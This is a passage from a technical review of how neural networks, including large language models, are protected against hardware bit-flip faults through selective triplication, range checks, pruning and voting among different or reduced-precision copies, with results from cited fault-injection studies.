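- Each neuron adds up many products, so a moderate error in one of them changes the sum only slightly.
- An activation function then transforms the sum. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0. If the right value is −3 and a fault changes it to −1, both become 0 and the error is gone.
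- Pooling keeps one value from each small group, often the largest. The group 5, 2, 1, 4 yields 5. If a fault turns the 2 into a 4, the result is still 5, but if it turns the 2 into a 9, the error gets through.
- The network finally picks the class with the highest score. If the scores are 7.4, 3.0 and 2.1, an error that lowers the first to 5.9 changes nothing.

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *R2F*, flipped random bits in the weights, inputs and intermediate results of three image classifiers that use 8-bit numbers. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores, which is a lenient test. Accuracy barely fell when fewer than five bits in a million were wrong, but it fell by 3.7 to 6 percent at 50 in a million.

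Besides its weights, a neuron usually has a bias, a number that it adds to its sum whatever the input. Errors in the bias are harder to absorb because, as Cano-Páez and colleagues point out, a wrong weight distorts only one of the neuron's inputs, while a wrong bias affects the whole neuron. In the networks they studied, biases made up only 1 to 5 percent of the parameters, so protecting them all would add little overhead.

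Whether a changed score is harmless also depends on how the score is used. It doesn't matter in a program that only outputs the name of a flower, as long as the same name still scores highest, but it can affect whether a car brakes if the car is designed to do so when the score for "pedestrian" exceeds some limit.

### Two networks in a neutron beam

Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, tried selective triplication on two small networks. One identifies three species of iris from flower measurements and has 19 weights in a hidden layer and an output layer. The other is a convolutional network with 1,848 weights that recognizes handwritten digits with about 94 percent accuracy. Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image to pick out local patterns, then combine those patterns in their last layers.

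Libano and colleagues called an error tolerable if the scores changed but the answer didn't, and critical if the answer changed. They placed each layer in its own region of the chip, so the position of a flipped configuration bit showed which layer the bit belonged to. They flipped every configuration bit of the iris network's logic and wiring, one at a time. The digit network was too large for that, so they injected about 13 million random faults into it.

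In the iris network, tolerable errors were about four times as common as critical ones, so full triplication would prevent about five errors for every one that would have caused a wrong answer.

The most sensitive part of the iris network was the hidden layer, where an error can spread to all the outputs. In the digit network it was the last layer, where an error is harmless only if it doesn't change which score is highest. A designer therefore can't rely on a simple rule such as protecting the first layer.

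Libano and colleagues triplicated the most sensitive layer of each network and exposed the chips to neutron beams. The iris network's 40 hours in the beam were equivalent to about 1.5 million years of natural neutron exposure at sea level, and the digit network's 20 hours were equivalent to more than 2.5 million years.

| Version | Added hardware | Faults masked | Reduction measured in the beam |
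|---|---|---|---|
| Iris network, hidden layer triplicated | 45% | 68% | 64% of all errors |
| Iris network, everything triplicated | about 200% | 94% | 85% of all errors |
| Digit network, last layer triplicated | 8% | about 40% | 14% of critical errors |

In the iris network, selective triplication removed nearly two thirds of the errors with less than a quarter of the extra hardware that full triplication needed. Moving the final vote of the fully triplicated version from the FPGA to an ordinary processor made almost no difference.

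Triplicating one layer of the digit network masked 40 percent of faults with 8 percent more hardware, but it reduced critical errors, the ones that produce wrong answers, by only about 14 percent. The layer stood out because its faults so often reached the output, but most of the errors they caused there must have been tolerable. The drop in critical errors could even be due to chance if the digit measurements were no more precise than the iris measurements, which had a statistical error of up to 15 percent of each value.

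Libano and colleagues could not test full triplication of the digit network because three copies did not fit on the chip. A designer who cannot switch to a larger chip may have to choose between partial protection and none.

### A procedure for choosing

The general method takes five steps:

1. Decide which faults to expect and which errors count as critical.
2. Inject faults into each part of the network and record how often they cause a critical error.
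3. Estimate how many critical errors each part contributes, taking into account how often faults hit it, and divide by the cost of triplicating it.
4. Triplicate the parts with the highest ratios until the budget runs out or the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Inject faults into the protected network, including its voters and extra copies, to check the result.

Cano-Páez and colleagues regard the two rounds of fault injection as a serious drawback, because each needs enough trials to be statistically reliable. The number of trials follows from a standard sampling formula, which they use in their own work:

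n = Z²p(1 − p)/e²

Here e is the margin of error, Z depends on the desired confidence, and p is the expected share of harmful faults, which is 0.5 in the worst case. For a margin of 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, Z is 1.96 and n is about 2,400. Ranking 50 layers then takes a manageable 120,000 injections, but ranking 10 million weights individually would take 24 billion.

The following example is invented. A network has three layers, and 10,000 faults hit it in proportion to the hardware each layer uses.

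| Layer | Share of hardware | Faults | Changed scores | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 120 |
| Middle | 70% | 7,000 | 700 | 60 |
| Last | 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

Triplicating a layer adds two more copies of it. If the voters are perfect and no two faults coincide, the designer has these options, among others:

| Layers triplicated | Added hardware | Changed scores prevented | Changed answers prevented |
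|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| First | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| First and last | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| All three | 200% | 100% | 100% |

Triplicating the first layer prevents six times as many wrong answers as triplicating the last, for twice the hardware. A designer who counted every changed score, instead of only changed answers, would mistakenly start with the last layer, where 70 percent of faults change a score. The digit network's figures of 40 and 14 percent may reflect the same mistake.

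In this example, protecting the first and last layers still leaves 30 percent of the wrong answers, so the network is only 3.3 times as reliable as before. Better voters or faster scrubbing cannot remove the remaining errors, because they come from a layer that has no copies. Selective triplication therefore suits a system that needs to be a few times more reliable, not a hundred times.

On a processor with fixed hardware, triplicating the chosen layers takes longer because the processor has to run them three times. Xu and colleagues chose the most fragile layers to triplicate and also retrained the network to cope with errors. At a high error rate, accuracy improved by between 1.9 and 13.7 percent, depending on how much extra running time they allowed, from none to 200 percent.

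### Ranking neurons and weights

A layer may contain both critical and nearly useless neurons, so Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2022) selected individual neurons rather than whole layers in *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* selects individual weights and triplicates the top 1 percent.

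Testing every weight by fault injection would take too long, so this method calculates a relevance score for each one. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed to input i = (contribution of i / sum of all contributions) × relevance of the neuron

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, those inputs receive relevances of 4, 3 and −1. The calculation then continues with the previous layer.

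Researchers tested AlexNet, an image classifier, with one bit in 10,000 flipped. Triplicating the 1 percent of weights with the highest relevance limited the loss of accuracy to at most 2 percent. When they instead triplicated the 1 percent with the largest values, accuracy fell below 30 percent.

This comparison proves little about random faults, because the test flipped bits in the critical weights, whereas a particle would usually hit one of the other 99 percent. In a network of 10 million 32-bit weights, an error rate of one bit in 10,000 would flip the highest exponent bit in about 1,000 weights, about 990 of them outside the protected 1 percent. Any one of these flips can ruin the network.

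Another problem is that relevance measures how much a weight contributes when it is correct, while the damage from such a flip depends on the weight's new value, which can be enormous even if the original was close to zero.

### Range checks and pruning

Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, tested partial triplication with faults spread over the whole network. They ranked channels, which are groups of weights that together produce one output of a layer. A channel's vulnerability is

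Σᵢ Σ_w (∂(Zᵢ − Zₜ)/∂w)² / (Zᵢ − Zₜ)²

where Zₜ is the highest score, Zᵢ the score of another class and w a weight in the channel. The formula measures how strongly a small change in the weights would shift the winning class's lead, compared with the size of that lead.

Their networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers and were extremely sensitive to bit errors. VGG-11, an image classifier with 9.2 million parameters, lost 24 percent of its accuracy when about 15 of its bits were flipped, or one in 20 million.

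When one bit in 10,000 was wrong, triplicating AlexNet's most vulnerable channels hardly helped unless nearly all channels were triplicated. Even with more than 90 percent protected, faults in the rest caused a large loss of accuracy.

A measure with much less overhead solved most of the problem. Ahmadilivani and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values that each channel produced on the training images. When the network is in use, any value outside this range is set to 0. With these checks, and extra copies only in the last layer, the three networks they tested lost less than 4 percent of their accuracy at error rates between one bit in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The checks increased the running time by at most 11.4 percent.

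The range also makes two copies nearly as good as three. If one copy's value is out of range, the network uses the other. For example, if a channel normally produces values from 0 to 6 and its two copies give 2.3 and 4 × 10³⁰, the network uses 2.3. If both values are in range but differ, the network uses the smaller one, since small errors usually do less harm than large ones. Duplicating every channel of AlexNet this way worked about as well as triplicating them, and increased memory use by 100 percent instead of 200.

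With the range checks in place, duplicating only the most vulnerable 15 percent of channels reduced the remaining loss of accuracy by 17 to 38 percent. The ranking helped only after the range checks had dealt with the enormous values, as one would expect from a formula that considers only small changes.

A designer can also use the same ranking to prune the network, deleting the parts that contribute least to its output and so saving memory and time. *HarDNN* (2020), which presents a method for finding vulnerable parts of image classifiers, notes that pruning is similar to choosing which parts to protect. Both rank the same parts with similar measures, then either delete the lowest-ranked or copy the highest-ranked. Cano-Páez and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Javidi, Ahsaei and Raji that triplicates the critical elements first and then removes redundant parameters.

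Ahmadilivani and colleagues worked in the opposite order and used two copies instead of three. They pruned the least vulnerable channels, briefly retrained the network, and then duplicated the most vulnerable 15 percent of the remaining channels.

| Network | Parameters left after pruning | Accuracy before and after pruning | Memory of the protected network, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
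| AlexNet | 16% | 73.2% and 72.4% | 81% less |
| VGG-11 | 85% | 92.9% and 92.0% | 3% less |
| VGG-16 | 83% | 73.2% and 72.4% | 4% less |

The protected version of AlexNet is smaller than the unprotected original and runs 6 percent faster. The protection still adds size and running time, since pruning alone would have made the network even smaller and faster. AlexNet was also far too large for its task. VGG-11 had less than half as many parameters and was much more accurate on the same images, but pruning it saved little.

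In these tests, the pruned networks withstood errors better than the originals, even though pruning removes redundancy that absorbs errors. This is probably because smaller networks have fewer bits that can flip. With one bit in 10,000 wrong, the original AlexNet has about 69,000 flipped bits and the pruned one about 11,000, before any duplication.

### Protection that depends on the input

All these methods choose which parts to protect in advance. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the same faults can be harmless for one image and disastrous for another. When an image is easy, the network scores the right class far above the others, so only a large error can change the answer.

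Their system uses a small second network to decide, for each image, which layers need protection. This predictor treats the image and the layers as points in a graph, linked in the order of calculation, and labels each as vulnerable or not. To train it, Xue and colleagues injected faults into many images and layers and measured the accuracy loss. They counted anything with an above-average loss as vulnerable.

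The scheme could control triplication, but Xue and colleagues tested it with checksums, which need much less extra computation. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The results are 17 and 39. The hardware also multiplies the same inputs by the sum of the rows, (4, 6), which gives 56. Since 17 + 39 = 56, the results are consistent. If a fault had turned the 39 into 47, the results would add up to 64, and the mismatch with 56 would reveal the error.

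The adaptive system reduced the extra computation by an average of 42 percent compared with a fixed selection of layers, with almost no loss of accuracy, and by 59 percent compared with checksums on everything. The savings varied widely. With a single fault, AlexNet's saving over the fixed selection was only 4 percent on one set of images but 82 percent on another.

Total running time fell by only 3 to 6 percent compared with using checksums everywhere, because checksums take little time. Triplication adds much more computation, so protecting only the sensitive parts could save more. If the same 59 percent reduction in extra work applied to triplication, that work would fall from 200 to about 82 percent of the original computation, but Xue and colleagues did not test this.

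The predictor was more than 95 percent accurate on several of the tasks. Its most serious mistake is labeling a vulnerable image as safe, because that image then gets less protection or none. A system that has to survive every single fault should not depend on the predictor.

*Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* combines both approaches. The method permanently protects the most vulnerable feature maps (the outputs of individual filters) and repeats the calculation for an image if the output looks vulnerable. It covered 99.78 percent of errors on average in networks with compressed number formats. Repeating a calculation does not help against a flipped bit in a weight, because the faulty weight would produce the same wrong result again.

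### How far to trust a ranking

A ranking of sensitive parts is valid only for the conditions under which the designer measured it. If the faults, the data or the number format change, the triplicated parts may no longer be the most sensitive ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ranking of layers depends on the type of fault. Libano and colleagues found similar patterns of tolerable and critical errors from injected faults and from a neutron beam, and suggested that sensitivity may be a property of the network itself. That is encouraging, but the beam test could not show which layer a neutron had hit, so it did not directly check the ranking. The studies also injected different faults. Libano and colleagues flipped configuration bits, Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped bits in stored parameters, and Xue and colleagues flipped bits in images and in the results of calculations. A layer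 with few weights and many calculations could easily rank low in one of these tests and high in another.

The results of Xue and colleagues leave little doubt that the input data affect which parts of a network rank as most sensitive. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy* criticises earlier rankings for depending on the input, but its own relevance scores also depend on it, because each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value that comes from the input. A designer can average the scores over many images, as long as those images resemble the ones the network will process in use.

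The number format may matter most. The thesis *Reliability-Aware Structural Pruning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Firdaus, 2025) reports that faults caused silent data corruption in ResNet-50 in 1.31 percent of cases with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 0.08 percent with 8-bit integers. In the 8-bit format, the sign bit was the most dangerous, and no single flip can produce the enormous values that made partial triplication fail in AlexNet. Selective triplication should therefore work better in 8-bit networks, although they also need it less.

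According to *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, even compressed networks are too large to test every possible fault, so designers have to rank the parts by sensitivity using a sample of faults. They should take that sample from the final network, after pruning and compression, because a ranking made earlier describes a different network.

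## Voting among smaller or different copies of a network

Selective triplication saves hardware by leaving part of a network without copies. A designer can also save hardware by copying the whole network but using fewer bits for each number in the copies, or by using smaller networks as the copies. These copies give slightly different outputs even when nothing is broken, so an ordinary voter, which needs working copies to give identical outputs, is unsuitable.

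Suppose two healthy copies output 127 and 128, and a broken third copy outputs 3. In binary, the healthy outputs are 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every position. If a voter takes the majority bit by bit, the healthy copies split their votes at each position, so the broken copy determines all eight bits and the voter outputs 3.

### Voters for answers that differ

Taking the middle value solves this case, since the median of 3, 127 and 128 is 127. A voter can also treat two outputs as equal if they differ by less than some threshold. The threshold has to be larger than the normal difference between healthy copies, so the voter misses any error smaller than that.

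A third option is to vote only on the networks' final answers. *Soft voting robustness in neural network* distinguishes hard voting, which picks the class that most networks chose, from soft voting, which averages the probabilities they gave to each class. The results can differ. If two networks give "car" a probability of 0.55 and "truck" 0.45, and a third gives them 0.05 and 0.95, hard voting picks the car and soft voting picks the truck. Soft voting's choice is sensible if the third network has detected something the others missed, but not if it is damaged. Averaging raw scores is riskier than averaging probabilities, because one flipped exponent bit can produce a score so large that it outweighs the scores from the other two networks.

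### One precise copy and two rough ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Reduced Precision Redundancy for Reliable Processing of Data*, describe using one full-precision copy and two that leave out the lowest bits. For the 8-bit value 183 (10110111), a copy that keeps only the upper four bits stores 176. A full-precision copy and a reduced one can differ by up to 15 without any fault, so the threshold is 15.

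If a fault changes the full copy from 183 to 247, it differs from both rough copies by 71. The rough copies agree, so the voter outputs 176, which is off by 7. If the fault only changes 183 to 191, the difference is exactly 15 and the voter passes on the wrong value. Liu and colleagues consider such small errors acceptable in applications such as image processing. They also note that subtracting and comparing takes much more circuitry than a majority vote. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only when the module is much larger than the voter, as in the 1962 analysis of module size.

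Saikawa and Tomioka applied this idea to single layers of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, in *Approximated Triple Modular Redundancy of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Residual Quantization* (2024). The full layer calculates with 8-bit numbers, and two smaller copies do the same work with three to seven bits. The voter converts the copies' outputs back to the original scale and calculates the mean absolute difference between each one and the full layer's output.

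| Difference from first small copy | Difference from second small copy | Conclusion | Output used |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no fault | full layer |
| large | small | first small copy is faulty | full layer |
| small | large | second small copy is faulty | full layer |
| large | large | full layer is faulty | one small copy, or the average of both |

They set the threshold so that a healthy layer would exceed it in one case in 1,000. They then flipped one bit in a chosen share of the full layer's output values, from 1 to 20 percent, and measured the network's accuracy on small pictures in ten classes. Without faults it was 91.8 percent. These are the results for the first layer, which was the most sensitive:

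| Output values with a flipped bit | No protection | Two 3-bit copies | Two 4-bit copies | Two 5-bit copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 8% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 78.1% | 91.7% |
| 14% | 54.1% | 58.7% | 89.7% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 39.7% | 70.3% | 89.9% | 91.9% |

With 4-bit or 5-bit copies, the protected network does better with 20 percent of the values damaged than with 8 percent. With 3-bit copies, accuracy starts to recover only above 15 percent. Damage at 8 percent already spoils many answers, but the difference often stays below the threshold, so the voter keeps using the faulty layer. More bits allow a lower threshold, which narrows this gap. Three identical copies would have no such gap, since the other two would outvote any faulty value in one copy.

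The other layers in the detailed tests were much easier to protect. For one layer in the middle of the network, two 3-bit copies kept accuracy at 91 percent or more at every fault rate. With that layer unprotected, accuracy was 84 percent at the highest rate.

The voter also can hardly detect a single error, because it averages the difference over a whole layer. The first layer of ResNet-20 outputs 16,384 values. One flipped bit changes one 8-bit value by at most 128 steps, which raises the average difference by less than 0.01 of a step. The design therefore suits a broken circuit that corrupts much of its output, the main danger Saikawa and Tomioka had in mind, rather than a single particle strike. Comparing each value separately would catch large single errors.

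When the full layer fails, the small copies' rounding errors reduce accuracy slightly. Saikawa and Tomioka reduce this loss with residual quantization, which rounds a number and then separately rounds the remaining error. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.7, 4-bit rounding turns a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, leaving an error of 0.034. This error can never exceed 0.05, so a second 4-bit number can represent it in much finer steps, as about 0.036. The two numbers add up to 0.236.

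With 4-bit copies of the first layer, this raised accuracy after a severe fault from 89.9 to 92.3 percent. It did not help with faults below the threshold. It also takes four small convolutions instead of one, because the inputs and the weights each consist of two parts. With 4-bit numbers, the four together require about as much multiplication as the original 8-bit layer.

Saikawa and Tomioka simulated the design in software and did not measure its area or power. As a rough guide, the size of a multiplier grows with the product of the two numbers' lengths. By that measure, two 4-bit copies add 50 percent to the multipliers and two 3-bit copies 28 percent, compared with 200 percent for full triplication. This leaves out the voter, which has to convert, subtract and average thousands of values. (Rough copies can also be combined with selective triplication. Cano-Páez and colleagues cite a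 2021 design by Hosseinkhani and Ghavami that uses approximate copies only for a network's critical parts. It takes less hardware but masks fewer errors.)

### Three copies of compressed weights

Another way to make the copies smaller is to compress the weights before copying them. Cano-Páez and colleagues report that Cheng, Chen and Chen did this in 2025 with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one learns to compress data and the other to reconstruct it. The system stores several copies of the compressed layers. To use the weights, it votes on the copies and decodes the result.

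The stored copies are identical, so the vote needs no tolerance and restores the compressed data exactly. But the decoder only approximates the original weights, so the network loses some accuracy even without faults. In Saikawa and Tomioka's design, a fault-free network almost always uses the full layer, so it loses almost no accuracy.

If compression reduces the weights to a quarter of their size, three copies take 75 percent of the original memory. One compressed copy protected by an error-correcting code with seven check bits per 32-bit word would take only about 30 percent, so the memory saved by compression is not a reason to choose triplication over the code. Compression also makes each flipped bit more dangerous, because the decoder may use one compressed number to reconstruct many weights. The decoder's own weights need protection too.

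Cheng, Chen and Chen designed the method against deliberate attacks on the weights. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest that it would also work against radiation.

### Three different networks

The copies can also be separate networks that have learned the same task. In *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues replaced three copies of the 110-layer ResNet-110 with an ensemble of three or four shallower networks of 20 to 56 layers. A circuit called the combiner adds up the networks' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

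The three-network ensembles needed about 1.7 times the lookup tables and registers of a single ResNet-110 and 0.75 times the multipliers, and ran at a similar speed. Three copies of ResNet-110 did not fit on the chip, so Gao and colleagues built one copy and gave the voter the correct outputs of the other two. This is a fair substitute as long as faults affect only one copy.

Because working networks can give different answers, the combiner cannot treat every disagreement as a fault. It leaves out a network's scores if that network finishes too early or too late, or if it disagrees with the ensemble's answer more than four times in a row. A working network is wrong on some pictures, but rarely on so many in a row.

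Gao and colleagues then flipped the chip's configuration bits one at a time, using 20 boards for two months. The triplicated ResNet-110 kept its full accuracy of 92.67 percent no matter which fault occurred in one copy's calculating circuits. The ensembles nearly always stayed above 90 percent. They beat 92.67 percent in 96 to 99.8 percent of cases because they started from about 94 percent and usually lost only a little accuracy to the faults.

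Faults in the combiner were more serious. Of the bits that affected its output, 20 percent reduced accuracy to below 40 percent when faulty. Gao and colleagues solved this with only two combiners. Faults that changed the chosen class always made the winning total too low, so when the combiners disagreed, the one with the higher total was right. In their tests, this restored full accuracy every time.

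### Three damaged networks

Luo, Zhou and Jiang (2026), in *Single Event Upsets Fault Tolerance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a much larger advantage for an ensemble. They trained networks of 20, 32 and 44 layers one after another, giving more weight each time to the pictures that the previous network had got wrong. The networks then vote on the class, and the votes of the more accurate ones count for more.

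Each network's vote has a weight that changes during use. If two networks agree and the third does not, the third loses up to 5 percent of its weight to the others. This can help even when two of the three networks are damaged. Suppose one damaged network always answers "ship" and the other always answers "frog". On a picture of a ship, the healthy network agrees with the first, so the second loses weight. On a picture of a frog, the first loses weight. On a picture of a dog, all three disagree, so an ordinary two-out-of-three vote would find no majority, but the healthy network wins the weighted vote because by then it has the most weight.

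Luo and colleagues compared this ensemble with three copies of ResNet-110, running 1,000 random trials at each of several rates of damage. When particles had corrupted 0.0032 percent of the weights, the ensemble correctly classified 79.2 percent of the small images in a ten-class set. The triplicated ResNet-110 classified about 26 percent correctly, a gap of 53 percentage points. On three other sets of images, the gap was between 47 and 63 points.

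These numbers look like a disaster for triplication, but they depend on where the baseline votes. Each copy of ResNet-110 runs with its own damaged weights, and the system votes only on the three final answers. ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million weights, so at this rate each copy contains

1.7 × 10⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 54

corrupted ones. The vote therefore compares three damaged networks. Triple modular redundancy promises a right answer only if two of the three modules work, and here usually none of them is intact. At high rates of damage, Luo and colleagues even found the triplicated system worse than a single ResNet-110 whose average accuracy had fallen to between 30 and 40 percent. The basic formula predicts this. If each copy is right 35 percent of the time and the copies fail independently, a majority is right only 28 percent of the time.

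Voting on each weight as the network reads it from memory would give a very different result. The vote on a weight can fail only if at least two of its three copies are corrupted. The expected number of such weights in the whole network is

3 × 1.7 × 10⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 0.005

In about 99.5 percent of trials, the vote would restore every weight exactly, and ResNet-110 would have its normal accuracy of 93.7 percent. Most of the remaining trials would turn out well too, because a bitwise vote fails only if the same bit is wrong in two copies. Even at the highest rate Luo and colleagues tested, which causes four times as much damage, the expected number of weights damaged in two copies is only 0.08. This assumes that the copies are far enough apart in memory for particles to damage them independently.

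The table compares the options. The last two rows are calculated, not measured.

| System | Stored weights | Operations per picture | Accuracy without damage | Accuracy with 0.032 per thousand of weights corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-110 copies, vote on the answer | 5.1 million | 750 million | 93.7% | about 26% |
| Ensemble of three smaller networks | 1.4 million | 210 million | 94.3% | 79.2% |
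| ResNet-110, vote on each weight | 5.1 million | 250 million | 93.7% | about 93.7% |
| The same ensemble, vote on each weight | 4.2 million | 210 million | 94.3% | about 94.3% |

Voting on the weights takes as much memory as the baseline but only a third of the arithmetic, because the network runs once. The ensemble alone needs far less memory than any of the other methods, so it remains a reasonable choice if memory is the main constraint and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

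An error-correcting code would usually protect the weights with less overhead, but it is less effective against the errors in this test. Luo and colleagues assumed that one particle often flips several neighbouring bits, as in radiation tests of 45-nanometre memory. In their model, 43 percent of upsets flip more than one bit. A code that corrects one bit per weight would leave about 23 of the 54 damaged weights unrepaired, unless the memory chip stores the bits of each weight away from each other.

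One advantage of voting on the answer is that it also protects against faults in the arithmetic. That explains why the triplicated ResNet-110 did so well in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the fault was in the circuits of one copy and the other two were intact. Luo and colleagues corrupted only stored weights, in all three copies at once. A system that must survive both kinds of fault can vote on the weights and run the calculation three times.

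### How the damage builds up

Luo and colleagues give a rate of 3.18 × 10⁻⁸ flips per bit per hour for inexpensive memory in the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where satellites encounter especially strong radiation. At that rate, ResNet-110 would have about 1.7 flips an hour, so it would take 31 hours of continuous exposure without repair for 54 weights to go wrong.

Luo and colleagues object to scrubbing because a wrong weight can do harm before the next scrub, and because frequent rewriting uses energy and wears out the memory. The first objection does not apply to a system that votes on every weight it reads, since the network never uses the wrong value. Scrubbing then only has to repair a flipped bit before the same bit flips in another copy. Even at this high rate, hourly scrubbing would leave one uncorrectable bit in about 700 years, if each particle flips bits in only one copy.

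The ensemble's smaller size explains much of its lead over three copies of ResNet-110. At an error rate of 0.032 per thousand weights, its three networks have about 9, 15 and 21 corrupted weights. In Luo and colleagues' error model, roughly one upset in 20 changes a weight's highest exponent bit, which does the most damage. The small networks have chances of about 64, 47 and 34 percent of avoiding any such upset, compared with about 6 percent for a copy of ResNet-110. At least two of the three small networks avoid these upsets in nearly half of all cases, compared with 1 percent for the three copies of ResNet-110.

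Size only partly explains the ensemble's advantage. When every system received the same number of upsets, the ensemble was still more accurate in most cases, most clearly above 25 upsets. With twice as much damage, 0.064 per thousand, the changing vote weights also raised accuracy by 6.5 to 7.4 points over the same kind of ensemble with fixed weights.

### Different mistakes, but no exact repair

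Three identical networks make the same mistakes. If an undamaged ResNet-110 misclassifies a cat as a dog, its copies do too, and the vote is unanimously wrong. Different networks can outvote such a mistake, much as separately written software protected the Space Shuttle against programming errors.

Voting improves accuracy modestly. If three networks were each right on 92 percent of pictures and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right on 98 percent. Gao and colleagues' ensembles reached about 94 percent, because the networks learned from the same pictures and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Gao and colleagues measure how much two networks differ by the share of pictures that exactly one of them gets right. This difference can matter more than the accuracy of each network. Replacing the 44-layer network in an ensemble with the slightly better 56-layer one made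 the ensemble worse, because the 56-layer network differed less from the other two.

For fault tolerance, the networks must not differ too much either. If each were good at different pictures, the others couldn't make up for the loss of one. Gao and colleagues therefore chose networks built from the same kind of layers and trained on the same pictures. Their ensembles were still more than 93 percent accurate when one network had failed completely.

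Different networks are much less useful for repair than identical copies. If identical copies disagree, something is broken, and the system can rewrite the faulty copy from the other two, but different networks may disagree only because a picture is hard to classify. Even after the combiner has identified a damaged network, the system cannot restore its weights from the healthy networks, because their weights are different, so it has to reload them from a protected copy stored elsewhere.

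## Large language models: three copies, repeated runs or training for faults

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes. Three copies take up 420 gigabytes, which requires at least six graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each instead of two. Such memory often already contains check bits, two bytes for every 32, which come to less than 9 gigabytes for the same model.

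Triplication also triples the arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one multiplication and one addition for nearly every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 140 billion operations per token with one copy and 420 billion with three.

Voting on each weight and calculating only once would have worked well for ResNet-110, but it saves much less in large language models. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that reading the weights from memory, rather than calculating with them, limits how fast a model generates text. A model that had to read three copies of every weight would generate text about a third as fast on the same hardware.

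Voting is also awkward because language models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, so three healthy copies would produce different texts unless they shared the same random numbers. The voter would also have to compare their outputs after every token, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, and one wrong token can change everything that follows. This puts the vote inside the feedback loop, as in the triplicated counter on a programmable chip. But each copy also stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in its key-value cache, and a vote on tokens does not repair a wrong value there.

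### Running the model again

If a fault is transient, the system can repeat the calculation on the same hardware. Let p be the probability that a fault spoils one run. The table compares the average number of runs per answer, assuming that faults are independent and that two wrong answers never match.

| Method | Average runs | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three runs and a vote | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
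| Two runs, and a third if they differ | 2 + 2p − p² | 2.0002 | 2.02 | 2.36 |
| One run with a perfect check, repeated after an alarm | 1/(1 − p) | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

Running the model twice, and a third time only after a mismatch, gives the same protection as always running it three times. A check that detects errors without a second run takes even less computing time. When faults are rare, nearly all the extra computing time comes from the check itself and from reruns after false alarms. If a check adds 5 percent to the computing time and wrongly rejects 1 percent of answers, the average total is about 1.06 times that of a single unchecked run. A rerun also delays the answer, which hardly matters for a chatbot but can matter for a flight control computer.

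### What one flipped bit does to a language model

How well this works depends on which faults cause harm and whether anyone notices them. Two fault-injection studies from 2026 examined these questions in different ways.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor while it ran a model. A register holds a number that an instruction is about to use, and that number may be part of the calculation or a memory address. *Not All Errors Are Equal* instead flipped bits in stored weights and layer results, a method that cannot reproduce address errors.

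| | Chai and colleagues | *Not All Errors Are Equal* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six, with 0.12 to 3.2 billion weights | three, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights |
| Measure of harm | crashes and changed output | loss of accuracy on 13 tasks |
| Effect of one flip | 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output | average accuracy fell by up to 5 points |
| Most harmful bit | highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number | highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number |
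| Most sensitive part | output layer | last three or four blocks of layers |

In Chai and colleagues' tests, the share of abnormal runs rose to 85.6 percent with eight flips per run. Independent flips, each with a 21.7 percent chance of doing harm, would have made 85.9 percent of runs abnormal, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently.

Most of the abnormal runs crashed, which helps a system that can rerun, because it needs no separate detector to notice a crash. Chai and colleagues ran each model 3,000 times with a single bit flip per run and counted 200 silent corruptions, runs that finished normally but with a different output. If 200 is the total for all six models, which fits their results for individual bits, about 1.1 percent of the runs were silently corrupted.

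Numerical errors caused 89 percent of the silent corruptions, and wrong addresses that still pointed to valid memory caused the rest. In one case, a bit flip changed 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations. Flips in the highest exponent bit led to silent corruption in up to 24 percent of runs, compared with about 1 percent or less for the lower bits tested. Faults in floating-point instructions accounted for 59 percent of silent corruptions. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because many of those instructions calculate addresses.

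The output layer, which turns the model's final internal values into a score for every possible token, was the most vulnerable component in all six models. In one model, more than 18 percent of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the final answer. For the normalization layers, which rescale values to a standard range, the share was generally below 2 percent.

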